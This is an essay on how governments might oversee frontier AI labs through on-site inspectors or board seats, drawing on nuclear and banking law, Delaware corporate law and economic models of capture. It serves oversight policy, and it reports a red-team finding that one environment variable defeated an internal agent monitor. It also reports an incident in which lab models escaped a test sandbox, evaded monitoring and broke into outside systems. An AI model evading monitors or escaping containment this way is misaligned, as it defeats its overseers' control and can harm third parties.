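# Resident inspectors and government board seats as ways for the public to oversee AI labs

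## The two arrangements and the three tests

Frontier AI labs are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. People inside these companies decide what to train, where to use it and when to release it, and a mistake could harm people who had no part in the decision. Governments can address that risk from outside, by writing rules, requiring reports or testing finished models, or they can put somebody inside the company. They have done the latter in other industries for decades, in two quite different forms.

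The first arrangement is the embedded supervisor, a public official who watches a single company continuously, has legal rights to information, and is backed by an agency that can use its enforcement powers if needed. At US nuclear plants, this role belongs to resident inspectors, who have an office on the site. At large banks, it belongs to examiners, who review the bank's books, controls and management. The second arrangement is the government director, a voting member of the company's board whom a government appoints or has the right to name.

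As of early December 2026, no government has announced that it has inspectors stationed at a frontier AI lab or holds a seat on the board of a leading American one. The nearest equivalents are private evaluators, whom a few labs have let in under their own agreements, and a board seat that the Chinese government obtained in 2021 at a subsidiary of ByteDance, TikTok's owner.

### A week at the plant, a week at the bank

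The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the US nuclear safety agency, started its resident inspector programme in 1978, a year before the accident at Three Mile Island. In a December 2022 backgrounder, the NRC counted about 150 resident inspectors, with at least two at every plant and some at fuel factories and construction sites.

*A Day in the Life of an NRC Resident Inspector*, an April 2013 NRC booklet, describes the inspectors' usual morning. The inspector goes through security like everyone else, walks to the control room and asks the operators what state the plant is in. The inspector then attends the "Plan of the Day" meeting, where plant officials go over scheduled work, and also reports the plant's status to the NRC's regional office every morning. The rest of the day goes to whatever looks most important for safety, which may be a pump test, a repair, the operators' logbook, or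 the corrective-action documents in which the company records its problems and what it did about them. Plant workers can bring complaints about their managers straight to the inspector.

WGLT's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission resident inspectors keep an eye on Clinton plant*, a public radio report from Illinois, follows two inspectors, Jeffrey Steward and Arsalan Muneeruddin. Their office inside the plant is officially federal land. They can enter any room at any hour, try to visit every room every couple of weeks, and drop in on the night shift. When the reactor shut down abruptly one January, they didn't know why at first. They asked questions, and the cause turned out to be an electrical fault 17 miles away.

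If a resident finds something urgent, the plant's managers hear about it at once, and the NRC considers whether to take enforcement action. The NRC publishes the inspection reports every quarter. It says a 2026 overhaul keeps two residents at each operating plant, but estimates that the overhaul will cut the hours of baseline inspection, the routine inspection every plant gets, by 38%.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the US, typically places its large-bank examiners at the main office of the bank they cover and tells applicants to expect to travel about 30% of the time. Supervisors spend most of their time reading the bank's internal figures on its business lines, risks and controls, which arrive daily, weekly, monthly or quarterly, and they do hardly any walking around the bank. They also meet regularly with people at the bank, from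 directors to specialists in one line of business, and ask them what convinced them that a particular decision was sound. From time to time, a team examines the bank's own data on a single subject.

Examiners mainly check whether the bank has a sound process for finding and managing its risks, and leave the risks themselves to the bank's managers. If the process falls short, examiners can issue a "matter requiring attention", a formal but usually confidential demand that the bank fix a problem. Supervising a large bank takes more people than inspecting a nuclear plant. In 2014 the Federal Reserve, which supervises the companies that own banks, had 15 to 20 staff working exclusively on each of the eight largest companies.

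Neither official needs to suspect wrongdoing before looking. Van Loo's *Regulatory Monitors* (2019) groups nuclear inspectors and financial examiners with the officials who check food factories and oil rigs, and defines them all by their authority to collect non-public information regularly without such suspicion. A police officer, by contrast, generally needs a warrant or probable cause to enter a private space.

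### Does the inspector have to be there?

Most of what a resident inspector does depends on three things that an agency could keep without a desk inside the plant. The law lets supervisors demand almost any document, information reaches them continuously instead of at an annual visit, and the same people stay with one company long enough to learn its habits.

Whether inspectors should be resident depends on the industry. Someone has to inspect a valve in person, but bank supervisors work mainly with documents and conversations. They disagree about residence. The OCC stations people at banks, while British regulators tend not to. Jonathan Fiechter, a former OCC official, led a review that urged the OCC to move resident examiners out of the largest banks and into shared space. American Banker reported that two of the worries behind it were that on-site examiners might get too close to the bank's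 managers and that a person who sees only one bank may miss a problem that runs across several.

An AI lab is more like a bank than a reactor in this respect, because its evidence is digital: logs of what models did, test results, and records from monitoring systems. A supervisor could read much of it from a government office. Security is part of the case for being on site. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, point out that remote evaluation often means exposing access credentials over the internet, and that a thief who obtained them might copy the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. They also expect people on site to get quicker answers and to notice things nobody thought to send them. Both points seem right, but neither requires a permanent office. Supervisors could read routine records remotely and visit when the work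 involves the inside of a model.

Charnock and colleagues are writing about private assessors, though, who are not public supervisors even when they work alongside a lab's engineers. An embedded evaluator works inside a lab under an agreement with the lab that sets what the evaluator may see and publish. Apollo Research, a private organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, signed such an agreement with OpenAI in November 2026. Under one of its terms, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo cannot publish what employees said in discussions unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that six companies have made voluntary pledges to the White House to hire external auditors by 31 December. Because the pledges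 are voluntary, these auditors also count as private.

### A director's year

A government director works mostly around the dates of board meetings rather than daily. The board of a large company may meet every month or two, though some boards meet only once a quarter. About a week before each meeting, directors receive the board papers: the chief executive's report, the financial results, a summary of the main risks, and the proposals that need a vote. The company's managers write nearly all of these papers. Small committees of directors on audit, risk or pay meet separately, see more detail in their own field, and report to the full board.

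Each year the board approves a budget and the annual accounts, votes on the largest investments and any mergers, and sets the chief executive's pay. Occasionally it replaces the chief executive. A director who wants to know more between meetings can ask for documents or talk to executives, usually through the chair. The government's appointee has one vote on the board and normally has the same fiduciary duty as the other directors, a legal duty of care and loyalty to the company and its shareholders. That duty can conflict with the appointee's responsibility to a minister.

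A board observer has fewer rights than a director. Observers may attend meetings and usually receive the papers, but they cannot vote, and companies often keep the right to exclude them from sensitive discussions. An observer seat may be enough for a government that only wants to listen, but not for one that wants to block decisions.

Governments get board seats through statute, ownership or contract, and the size of a shareholding can matter less than the terms attached to it. In April 2021, a firm owned by three Chinese state entities bought 1% of Beijing ByteDance Technology in a deal that let the government appoint a director, Euronews (2021) reported. The seat went to Wu Shugang, a government official, according to South China Morning Post's *Chinese government takes minority stake, board seat*. ByteDance said the subsidiary related only to some of its video and information platforms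 in China, so the state had bought a vote on the subsidiary's board, not the parent company's.

A larger stake can bring less influence over the board. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, relayed a Financial Times report that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had suggested that leading AI companies give US sovereign funds 5% of their equity. Without a contractual right to name a director, a holder of 5% votes its shares like any other shareholder.

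### The decisions at stake

Five kinds of decision at a lab matter most here.

- Starting a large training run. This commits a great deal of computing power to a model whose abilities nobody knows exactly in advance.
- Internal deployment, the lab's use of its own models, often unreleased ones, in its research and operations. The models write code, run experiments and help to train or monitor other models.
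- Release: whether to let outsiders use a model, and with what safeguards. If the lab publishes the weights it cannot take them back.
- Security, which covers keeping thieves away from the weights and also keeping the models themselves inside the systems where they are supposed to stay.
- The response to incidents: what to shut down, whom to tell, and when to start again.

A board might expect to approve the money for a training run and to hear about a major release. Staff settle much of the rest, often without thinking of it as a safety decision. In March 2026 METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, had one person spend three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. Charnock and colleagues report that changing a single environment variable, a small software setting, made the system misclassify the agents' traffic, which made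 monitoring much less likely. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, so it seems very unlikely that a board paper would have mentioned it.

Incidents also start at low levels of a company, where whoever is on duty makes the first decisions. In July 2026, models inside OpenAI exploited a weakness in the closed environment where the company was testing them, evaded internal monitoring and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Later decisions are bigger. After the incident, OpenAI temporarily slowed its model development, a step that a board could reasonably expect to discuss.

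A board could reserve for itself some decisions that staff now make, for instance by requiring a committee's consent before any model above some level of capability goes into internal use. Until it does, a government director will mostly hear about internal deployment and security after the fact, if at all.

### Information, leverage, independence

Three tests help compare the two arrangements. The first is information, meaning what the overseer learns, how early, and how much of it reaches the public. A resident inspector and a bank examiner may know their companies equally well, but the NRC publishes its findings each quarter, while most of what the examiner finds stays confidential. Van Loo observes that the public cannot see most decisions of this kind and that courts often cannot review them. Directors also owe the company confidentiality, so a government director can be well informed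 without the public learning anything new.

Leverage is the ability to change a company's decision, by order, vote, penalty or the credible threat of one. Its strongest form is stop authority, the power to halt a specified action such as a training run or a release. Some inspectors have something close to this. Van Loo gives the example of officials who can order an oil-drilling operation to shut down immediately. An inspector who is unhappy with a company can also put pressure on it by coming back more often and asking for more, which uses up its time and money even if no penalty follows. A director's leverage is a vote and the chance to persuade the other directors. On a board of nine, one vote decides nothing unless four colleagues agree or the company's rules give that director a veto.

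An overseer passes the test of independence by reaching the same judgement whether or not it suits the company or the politicians who appointed the overseer. Independence from politicians is a current issue in AI. The US government's AI safety centre, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is an independent division of the Commerce Department, yet its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). An inspector from such a body could be entirely independent of the labs and still be under pressure to reach the conclusions an administration wanted. A government director faces the same pressure more directly if a minister can decline to reappoint them.

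The tests pull against each other. Being close to a company improves what the overseer learns and makes it harder to stay detached.

### Capture and co-optation

The familiar danger for inspectors is regulatory capture. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, uses the term for a regulator who acts in the interest of the regulated industry rather than the public. One cause is money, typically the prospect of a well-paid job at the company later. The other is that inspectors who spend every day among a company's staff, and respect them, slowly come to see problems as the staff do, even without any bad faith.

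The NRC's internal rules target this second route. Inspectors must disclose existing relationships with plant personnel, the NRC discourages them from social activities with plant employees, and no inspector may stay at one plant for more than seven years. "Be friendly with the site employees, but you can't be friends," Muneeruddin told WGLT; he cannot, for example, take them out to dinner.

Co-optation is a different problem, and board seats are more exposed to it. An organisation co-opts outsiders when it absorbs them into its leadership or policy-making to ward off a threat to its stability. The sociologist Philip Selznick developed the idea in *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), a study of the Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal corporation that built dams and promoted better farming in a poor region of the American South. Established farming interests could have made trouble for the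 authority, so it gave much of its agricultural programme to the region's land-grant colleges, which had close ties to the main farmers' lobby. The authority got local support, but the newcomers pulled its land and farm policies towards their own.

Selznick distinguished that case from one in which outsiders visibly share responsibility but get no power. A lone government director at an AI lab could easily end up in the second position. The company could answer its critics by pointing out that the government's appointee was present when the board approved the release, and the government would then find it awkward to attack the decision. But the farm interests did change the authority, because it needed them. A lab that depended on the state for contracts, electricity or permission to export might similarly give a government director more influence than a single vote provides.

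A captured inspector is failing at the job, but a co-opted director may be doing the job properly, because company law requires directors to act in the company's interests. The NRC's remedy for capture, rotating inspectors every few years, is therefore much less useful for a board seat, since each new director has the same duty.

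## What the law lets each one see, order and reveal

If an AI lab gave a government a board seat, existing company law would settle most of what the new director could read, vote on and repeat outside the company. Inspectors get their powers from laws that cover reactors and banks, so a legislature would have to write a new law for AI labs, which it could model on those two long-established ones.

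### What an inspector may look at

Section 50.70 of the federal nuclear regulations, the NRC's *Inspections*, requires every licensed company to open its records, premises and activities to inspectors and to give them a rent-free office on request. The suggested size is 250 square feet at a site with one reactor. The company pays for heat, light and cleaning, and the NRC supplies the furniture. The office must offer "visual and acoustic privacy", which helps if a worker wants to complain about a manager.

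Reactor owners must give resident inspectors "immediate unfettered access", equivalent to that of regular plant employees, once the inspectors have shown identification and passed the usual controls for security, radiation and personal safety. Owners must also make sure their staff don't announce an inspector's arrival unless the inspector asks them to. According to an NRC paper, the agency stressed the comparison with employees because commenters on the draft had recommended it. Arguments over access continued after the rule appeared. Two months later, in October 1979, Wisconsin Electric Power Company wrote a letter, now in NRC files, about an inspector who had questioned the access procedures at its Point Beach plant.

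Access "like an employee" would be a weak standard at an AI lab, where most employees cannot open the model weights or read every monitoring log. Charnock and colleagues suggest a better standard, which is to give private evaluators the same access as staff who do similar risk assessments, or as senior alignment researchers, who study whether models behave as their developers intend. They would also require the lab to give reasons whenever it refuses a request.

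Congress gave bank examiners broader access. Section 481 of Title 12 of the U.S. Code, *Appointment of examiners; examination of member banks, State banks, and trust companies*, allows "a thorough examination of all the affairs of the bank" as often as the Comptroller of the Currency, who heads the OCC, thinks necessary. The examiner can question the bank's officers and agents under oath. If an affiliate of the bank refuses to cooperate, the bank faces a penalty of up to $5,000 a day and could in principle lose its charter. Van Loo notes that deceiving an examiner can lead to prison.

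The same section makes banks pay for their own examination through fees that do not count as government money. This protects the OCC from a hostile budget committee, but it also makes the agency financially dependent on the industry it supervises.

Banks, like AI labs, have secrets worth stealing. In July 2026 the Federal Reserve (2026) and two other banking agencies announced a joint approach to banks' most sensitive information. The agencies keep access to it at all times during an examination. In return, they promise to warn a bank within 72 hours of discovering an actual or possible breach of confidential supervisory information, unless the law prevents it. An AI agency holding records from inside several labs would tempt thieves, and the labs could reasonably demand at least the same promise.

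US constitutional law allows routine inspection. Environmental inspectors, for example, can get an administrative warrant without evidence of a violation if the search is part of a "general neutral administrative plan", according to Van Loo. A law that assigned a supervisor to every lab above a certain size would probably meet that test, but a law that let officials pick a single lab because its chief executive had displeased the president might not.

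### The inspector reports and the agency orders

Neither the nuclear rule nor section 481 lets the on-site inspector or examiner halt anything. A bank examiner's formal duty is to send the Comptroller "a full and detailed report", a nuclear inspector reports to the NRC, and more senior officials hold the power to issue orders. In many agencies, however, Van Loo found that the inspectors themselves investigate, settle cases and file formal charges.

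The NRC can modify, suspend or revoke a plant's licence. Its procedural rules let it make an order effective immediately when public health or safety requires it. The company may then ask for a hearing, but it normally has to obey in the meantime. This strong power to stop a plant depends on the licence, which every commercial reactor in the US must have to operate. A country that did not license AI labs would need another legal basis for ordering them to stop.

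Enforcement is slower under banking law. The main enforcement powers are in section 1818 of Title 12 of the U.S. Code. An agency that believes a bank is breaking the law or engaging in an "unsafe or unsound practice" serves a notice of charges and sets a hearing, normally 30 to 60 days later. If the agency proves its case, it can issue a cease-and-desist order, which takes effect 30 days after the bank receives it. Even a quick case therefore takes about two months, unless the bank consents or asks for an earlier hearing.

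With these orders, the agency can make a bank stop a practice, limit its activities or growth, sell an asset, cancel a contract or hire qualified managers. At an AI lab, the equivalent might be an order to stop using one of its models internally, or to hire a competent head of security before training a larger model.

In an emergency, the agency can issue a temporary order, which takes effect as soon as it is served. The agency must first determine that the practice is likely to do serious damage before the ordinary case ends, for instance by making the bank insolvent or harming its depositors. The bank then has ten days to ask a federal court to lift the order.

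A less famous clause on record-keeping may be the most useful one for AI. If a bank's books are so incomplete that the agency cannot determine the bank's financial condition through normal supervision, the agency can temporarily stop whatever activity caused the gap, without having to prove that money is missing. If an AI lab's logs were too incomplete to establish what its agents had been doing, a similar clause would let a regulator halt those agents without first proving that they had done harm.

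The agency can also remove a bank's officers and directors and ban them from the whole industry. To do so, it must show three things: misconduct, which includes a breach of fiduciary duty; harm to the bank or its depositors, or a benefit to the person; and either dishonesty or wilful or continuing disregard for the bank's safety. This is hard to prove, but bankers know the agency has the power, so they take an examiner's suggestions more seriously.

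### A narrower test for banks

Most supervision happens through matters requiring attention, which rank well below formal orders. Until recently, a weak process could be enough for a bank to receive one. Since 2 November 2026, it has generally not been enough at banks supervised by the OCC or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC).

The two agencies' new rule, published in the Federal Register (2026), lets them issue a matter requiring attention only for an actual violation of banking law, or for imprudent conduct that has materially harmed the bank's finances, could reasonably be expected to do so, or puts the deposit insurance fund at material risk. If an enforcement order for an unsafe or unsound practice is based on future harm, that harm must be "likely". The agencies will treat a smaller harm as material at a riskier bank. Examiners can still make informal observations about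 weak policies, but nobody has to act on these or show them to the bank's board. The Federal Reserve did not join the rule but adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine "Unsafe or Unsound Practices"* (2026).

Supporters complained that bank staff were spending more and more of their time on examiners' demands, many of them unrelated to financial risk. One argued that regulators were making policy in private, bank by bank, when they should have been writing public rules. Opponents replied that weak policies and procedures can be an early sign of financial trouble, and that in 2008 regulations had failed to keep up with banks' products. The agencies answered that their supervisory experience did not support the claim about early signs. They also cited Silicon Valley Bank's failure in 2023 as a reason to concentrate on large financial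 risks.

For AI, the opponents have the stronger argument. A bank's main risk eventually appears in numbers that everyone knows how to read, but a lab's worst risks may give no comparable warning, and a supervisor may be able to see only a bad process beforehand. The older idea of an unsafe practice, which a federal official set out for Congress in 1966, covered imprudent conduct whose *possible* consequences included "abnormal risk". Agents that will probably behave well but could do something terrible fit that description, though it would be much harder to call the terrible outcome likely.

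The change also shows that examiners' independence is limited. Congress did not change the term "unsafe or unsound practice," but the agencies defined it more narrowly, which left examiners less room to act. Van Loo observes that presidents, agency heads and interest groups can expand or dismantle this sort of monitoring more easily than other regulation, because the law that usually governs agency procedure does not cover it. A legislature that wanted AI inspectors to have lasting authority would have to put the test for harm in the statute.

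### What gets out

Companies can ask the NRC to keep trade secrets out of its published inspection reports, and some security details stay private. Bank examinations are much more secret. Under the OCC's regulations, examination reports, letters to the bank and even an examiner's recollections belong to the Comptroller, and no current or former OCC employee may disclose them without authorization. An examiner who gets a subpoena must notify the agency, and may have to appear in court and decline to answer.

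The bank also needs the OCC's permission to show the examiners' findings to almost anyone except its own directors, officers, employees, lawyers and auditors, and consultants who sign an agreement. A government director at a bank would therefore normally be able to see the findings, but could not give them to the minister who made the appointment unless the OCC agreed.

The confidentiality rules have exceptions. Under section 481, the Comptroller may publish an examination report if the bank has not complied with its recommendations within 120 days, after giving the bank 90 days' notice. Section 1818 requires the agencies to publish final enforcement orders every month, though they may delay publishing an order if doing so would seriously threaten a bank's safety. Enforcement hearings are open to the public unless the agency decides that an open hearing would be against the public interest.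 The publication rules in the U.S. Code do not authorize the agencies to withhold anything from Congress.

Defenders of secrecy usually argue that banks will speak frankly only if they trust the agency not to repeat what they say, and that published criticism could start a bank run. OCC (2026), which proposes loosening the rules, accepts both points but concludes that the current rules favour confidentiality too much. The proposal would let banks share supervisory findings without approval in six situations, such as negotiating a merger or hiring a senior executive, and would delete a reference to criminal penalties. The FDIC has made a similar proposal but would keep its language on criminal referrals, according to Morrison Foerster's *FDIC and OCC Propose Substantive Updates to Treatment of Non-public Information*. The OCC says that too much secrecy makes it harder for the public to hold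 the agency to account, but most of the new recipients would be affiliates, business partners and other insiders.

Neither argument for secrecy fully applies to AI. A lab has no depositors who could suddenly withdraw their money, so a run is much less of a concern. It does have technical secrets, and a report that described a security flaw before the lab had fixed it would help attackers. That is a reason for redaction and short delays, as in the nuclear industry, but not for keeping everything an inspector learns confidential. Candour is the harder problem, since engineers may well tell an official less if they expect their words to appear in a quarterly report.

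### What a Delaware director may do

A director's rights come mostly from the law of the state where the company is incorporated. OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are Delaware public benefit corporations, whose charters commit them to a public purpose alongside profit. Alphabet, Google's parent, is an ordinary Delaware corporation. But xAI is now part of SpaceX, which moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas in 2024.

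Delaware law gives directors broad access to company information. Section 220(d) of the state's General Corporation Law allows any director to examine the company's books and records for a purpose reasonably related to the director's position. If the company refuses, the director can go to the Court of Chancery, the state's business court, where the company has to prove that the purpose is improper.

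A director's right to inspect the company's "books and records" comes close, on paper, to a bank examiner's access. But a director must first know what to ask for, usually has no staff of their own, and cannot put an engineer under oath. The right might cover last month's monitoring report, but it is much less clear whether it covers a login to the monitoring system.

Power belongs to the board as a body, so a single director cannot give anyone orders, such as telling an engineer to switch off an agent. Under section 141, if there is a quorum, a majority of the directors present at a meeting decides. On a board of nine with the default quorum of five, three votes can carry a motion if only five directors attend. Section 141 also allows the charter to give a particular director extra voting power or to require a larger majority. If shareholders agreed, the charter could give a government director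 a veto over releases.

Directors must use their votes for the benefit of the company. This duty of loyalty allows them to consider safety. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), shareholders sued the directors of an ice-cream maker after a fatal listeria outbreak. Delaware's Supreme Court let the case proceed because the shareholders had plausibly alleged that the board had no system for overseeing food safety. A government director could cite that decision when asking for regular board reports on agent monitoring. Once a reporting system exists, though, courts seldom hold directors liable for taking a legal business risk that turns out badly.

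Directors of public benefit corporations have more freedom. Section 365 requires them to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in the charter. A government director at Anthropic could therefore vote for a costly delay on public-safety grounds without breaching their duty to the company. Another director could lawfully vote against it on the same facts, since the law protects almost any informed and disinterested decision. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, and they generally need 2% of the shares.

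### Telling the ministry

*Kalisman v. Friedman* (2013) is the best-known Delaware case on what a director may share with the investor behind the appointment. Jason Kalisman sat on the board of Morgans Hotel Group, and his investment firm was a large shareholder. The other directors had excluded him from discussions with the company's lawyers about a major transaction. The court held that a board cannot withhold information from a director merely because the majority disagrees with that director. A board can withhold information if the director agreed to the limit in advance, if the board openly forms a committee without the director, or if the two sides are so clearly opposed that the director can no longer expect to share the company's lawyers.

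The court also said that when everyone understands a director to be a shareholder's representative, the shareholder is generally entitled to the same information as the director. This could help a ministry with a seat, though its position differs from that of Kalisman's firm. The firm wanted its shares to do well, while a ministry may be deciding whether to fine the company or stop its next release. The more the government acts as a regulator, the more easily the board can argue that the two sides are opposed and withhold information. A lab would probably also insist on a confidentiality agreement before granting the seat. Even where the director is allowed to share information, it goes no further than the ministry.

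Another obstacle for serving federal officials is Section 208 of Title 18, which makes it a crime for them to take part personally and substantially in a government matter if they know that an organisation they serve as a director has a financial interest in it. An official on a lab's board could not also help test its models for the government or decide whether it had broken the rules.

The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel went further in a 1996 opinion about FBI staff on the boards of outside organisations. It concluded that section 208 generally forbids officials to serve on such boards even as part of their government job, because a director owes loyalty to the organisation and an official owes it to the United States. An official can still serve if a statute authorises it, if the agency grants a waiver, which it can do in some cases, or if the organisation releases the official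 from the conflicting duty and state law permits this. In 2013, ethics regulators exempted official service on the boards of nonprofits, but not of companies. On its face, that exemption might allow a federal official to join the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, but not the company's own board.

Governments can avoid this by appointing a private citizen, to whom the criminal statute normally doesn't apply. But there is then much less reason to expect the appointee to follow the government's wishes.

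More seats create a different legal risk. If a government set up a national AI company and kept control of its board, the company could have to respect its users' constitutional rights. In *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995), an artist sued Amtrak, the passenger railway, for refusing to display his political billboard at Penn Station in New York. The Supreme Court held that Amtrak was part of the government under free-speech law because the government had created it by special law to pursue public goals and had kept permanent authority to appoint a majority of its directors. A single government seat at a privately founded lab falls far short of those conditions.

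### The unmonitored agents

Suppose engineers at a lab discover that one in twenty of its internal AI agents has been running outside the monitoring system for a month. The agents write code and launch experiments. To be safe, the lab would have to pause them for two weeks, which would delay a large training run. Managers decide to leave them running while somebody repairs the monitoring. Nobody has been hurt, and no law specifically requires the monitoring.

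Under a new AI law that borrowed from both the nuclear and the banking statutes, a supervisor might hear about the gap from an engineer on Monday or read about it in the internal incident log on Tuesday. If the engineers wrote nothing down and the supervisor was reading about something else, the gap could stay hidden for weeks. But the supervisor could read the raw records without an invitation, and under a nuclear-style rule nobody could warn the team that an official was coming to look.

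The supervisor who finds the gap tells the lab's managers and the agency the same day, and probably nobody else. The managers may agree to pause, if only because they expect many more questions if they refuse. If they don't agree, what the agency can order depends on how Congress drafted the law. With the NRC's power to issue immediate orders, it could stop the agents that week if it judged that public safety required it. An order under the ordinary banking procedure would take about two months, and the training run might be over by then. A temporary order would be fast, but it could fail if the law required serious damage to be *likely*, because the agents will most likely do nothing bad. The clause on incomplete records fits best, because for a month nobody has had a reliable account of what the agents did. The agency could use that clause to stop the agents until the lab restored a reliable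 account.

Under a nuclear-style system, the public might read about the episode in a report at the end of the quarter. Under a bank-style system, the public would learn of it only if the case ended in a published order. If the managers complied after a private warning, the episode would normally remain confidential.

A government director, one of nine on the board, might not hear about this at all, because managers may consider it an engineering matter and leave it out of the board papers. If they include it, the director might read a paragraph about it five weeks later. Charnock and colleagues recommend sending serious or unresolved findings by outside evaluators to the board or another oversight body, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. If a lab did the same with its own staff's findings, the director would hear about them sooner.

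Once informed, the director can demand the monitoring records under section 220(d) and sue if the company stalls. The case would move faster than most lawsuits, but two weeks of unmonitored agents would be over well before it was decided. The director can discuss the matter with the rest of the board and, unless the terms of the seat forbid it, with the ministry, but still needs a majority of the board to stop the agents.

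A director who loses the vote can have the dissent recorded in the minutes, or resign. If a director of a listed company such as Alphabet resigns over a known disagreement about the company's operations, policies or practices, the company must report the resignation in a public filing within four business days. Such a resignation is the most reliable lawful way for the public to hear about the dispute from the director's side, but the government loses its seat, at least until it can name a replacement.

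A director has one advantage over an inspector because the board, if a majority agrees, can stop the agents the same afternoon for any sensible reason. It does not have to show likely harm, missing records or a breach of any rule, and its own managers would be very unlikely to sue it.

| | Nuclear resident inspector | Bank examiner | Government director at a Delaware company |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Access** | Records, premises and activities; immediate entry, like a plant employee's | "All the affairs of the bank"; can question officers under oath | Board papers, plus books and records for a purpose related to the role; can sue if refused |
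| **Duty** | To the NRC and the public | To the OCC and the public | To the company and its shareholders; a public benefit corporation adds a duty to balance other interests |
| **Disclosure** | The NRC publishes reports, minus trade secrets and some security details | Findings stay confidential; agencies publish final orders | Confidential; may sometimes share with the appointing ministry, but not with the public |
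| **Power** | Reports problems; the NRC can issue orders that take effect at once | Reports problems; the agency can issue orders, usually after a hearing, and remove managers | One vote, unless the charter grants more; a majority can stop almost anything |

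## What economic theory predicts about inspectors and directors

The law can set what an inspector may read and what a director may vote on, but it can't determine whether managers will volunteer bad news or whether the official who hears it will pass it on. Economists have studied both questions with simple models in which people have different information and goals. They mostly had ordinary companies and regulated monopolies in mind, but the same problems would come up at an AI lab.

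### What the chief executive tells the board

A board both advises the chief executive and checks on them. *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2005) shows how these two jobs can conflict. The board does both better when it knows more, and it gets most of its information from the chief executive. In the model, the chief executive values good advice but wants slightly different projects from the shareholders and enjoys being in charge. Telling the board more improves its advice, but also makes the board more likely to impose its own choice.

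In simplified notation, let A be what the better advice is worth to the chief executive, p the extra chance that a better-informed board steps in, and b the value of staying in control. There is also a consolation, v, because a chief executive who is going to lose control would rather lose it to a board that knows what it is doing. The chief executive tells the board if

A + pv ≥ pb.

If b is larger than v, the chief executive shares the information with the board only while p is at most A/(b − v). With made-up values of A = 2, b = 12 and v = 2, that limit is 20%. A more independent board monitors harder, which raises p, and once p passes the limit the chief executive stops sharing the information. Shareholders can therefore do better with a friendly board, which gets the information, than with a tough one.

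A government director would usually be on the tough side. One vote in nine barely changes p, but the effect could be larger if other directors defer to the appointee on safety. Since directors normally all get the same papers, managers who wanted to keep something from the government might keep it from the whole board. The model leaves out this possible drawback because it treats the board as a single person, but it has to be weighed against whatever the director learns.

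Adams and Ferreira assume that the board can't punish managers for withholding information, because part-time directors often don't know what they should have been told. A rule requiring staff to report every serious incident to the board would make that assumption less realistic.

It would also help if the board could commit in advance to how it will act. Baldenius, Meng and Qiu (2016), in *Biased Boards*, find in a related model that if the chief executive knows much more than the board, any bias on the board should be towards the chief executive when the board can't commit itself, and against the chief executive when it can. Managers at an AI lab know far more than their directors, so a government director would probably do less damage to candour if the board had agreed beforehand how it would respond to bad news.

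Some countries have one board to advise and another to supervise. Adams and Ferreira find that if the advisers keep what they hear to themselves, the chief executive tells them everything, and making the supervisors more independent doesn't reduce that candour. But the supervisors often lack the chief executive's information. An inspector is in much the same position, except that the law lets the inspector read the records whether or not the chief executive chooses to share information.

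### What silence is worth

Tirole (1985), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, describes a chain of three people: a principal who wants something done, an agent who does it, and a supervisor who watches the agent and reports to the principal. If the supervisor and agent cannot make secret deals, the principal can pay the supervisor a flat wage and expect an honest report, because the supervisor gains nothing by lying.

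Secret deals can ruin this arrangement. In Tirole's example, an engineer checks a sample of a worker's output for faulty pieces. If the worker can reward the engineer for undercounting and the principal has no other evidence of quality, the engineer's report is worthless. The engineer can be useful again if the principal also sees something else that depends on quality. An AI agency would likewise be in a stronger position if it tested the lab's models itself instead of relying entirely on its inspector's word.

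The reward for silence is seldom cash, and Tirole mentions jobs for civil servants, contractors who take the blame for officials' failures, and affection and respect. These rewards are easier to exchange over a long relationship, which is an argument for rotating inspectors, as the NRC does.

Laffont and Tirole (1988), in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, work out what honesty costs. In their model, a legislature relies on an agency to find out how efficient a regulated monopoly is, and an efficient firm makes more money if the legislature doesn't know. The agency can hide what it finds but can't invent evidence. Let S be the value of silence to the firm, and R the extra reward an official gets for reporting. Each dollar of benefit that reaches the official costs the firm 1 + k dollars, because favours carry legal risk and many officials care about public service. The official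 stays honest if

R ≥ S/(1 + k).

Suppose an inspector's silence is worth $10 million to a lab, and the lab must spend $20 to give the inspector $1 worth of benefit. The lab could then offer up to $500,000 worth of benefit, so honesty must be worth at least that much to the inspector, which is far more than a civil servant earns in a year. A government could pay inspectors for findings, make it more expensive for labs to do them favours, or reduce how much a lab gains from silence. Laffont and Tirole find that the best policy includes reducing that gain, even though doing so sacrifices some efficiency.

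The more an inspector's report can harm a lab, the more the lab would gain from the inspector's silence. Inspectors with the authority to stop a lab's work therefore need stronger protection against capture than inspectors with less power. One protection might be to have several people see the same evidence, so that buying off one of them achieves little.

Banning inspectors from taking jobs at the lab would make it harder for the lab to reward leniency, but De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, find that a rule based on what the official reported usually works better than a blanket ban. They agree that firms may prefer job offers to bribes, since hiring a lenient official publicly shows the next one that leniency is rewarded. At an AI agency, a rule based on reports might let an inspector who had reported serious problems join the lab at once, while one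 who had found nothing had to wait. Such a rule could tempt inspectors to exaggerate.

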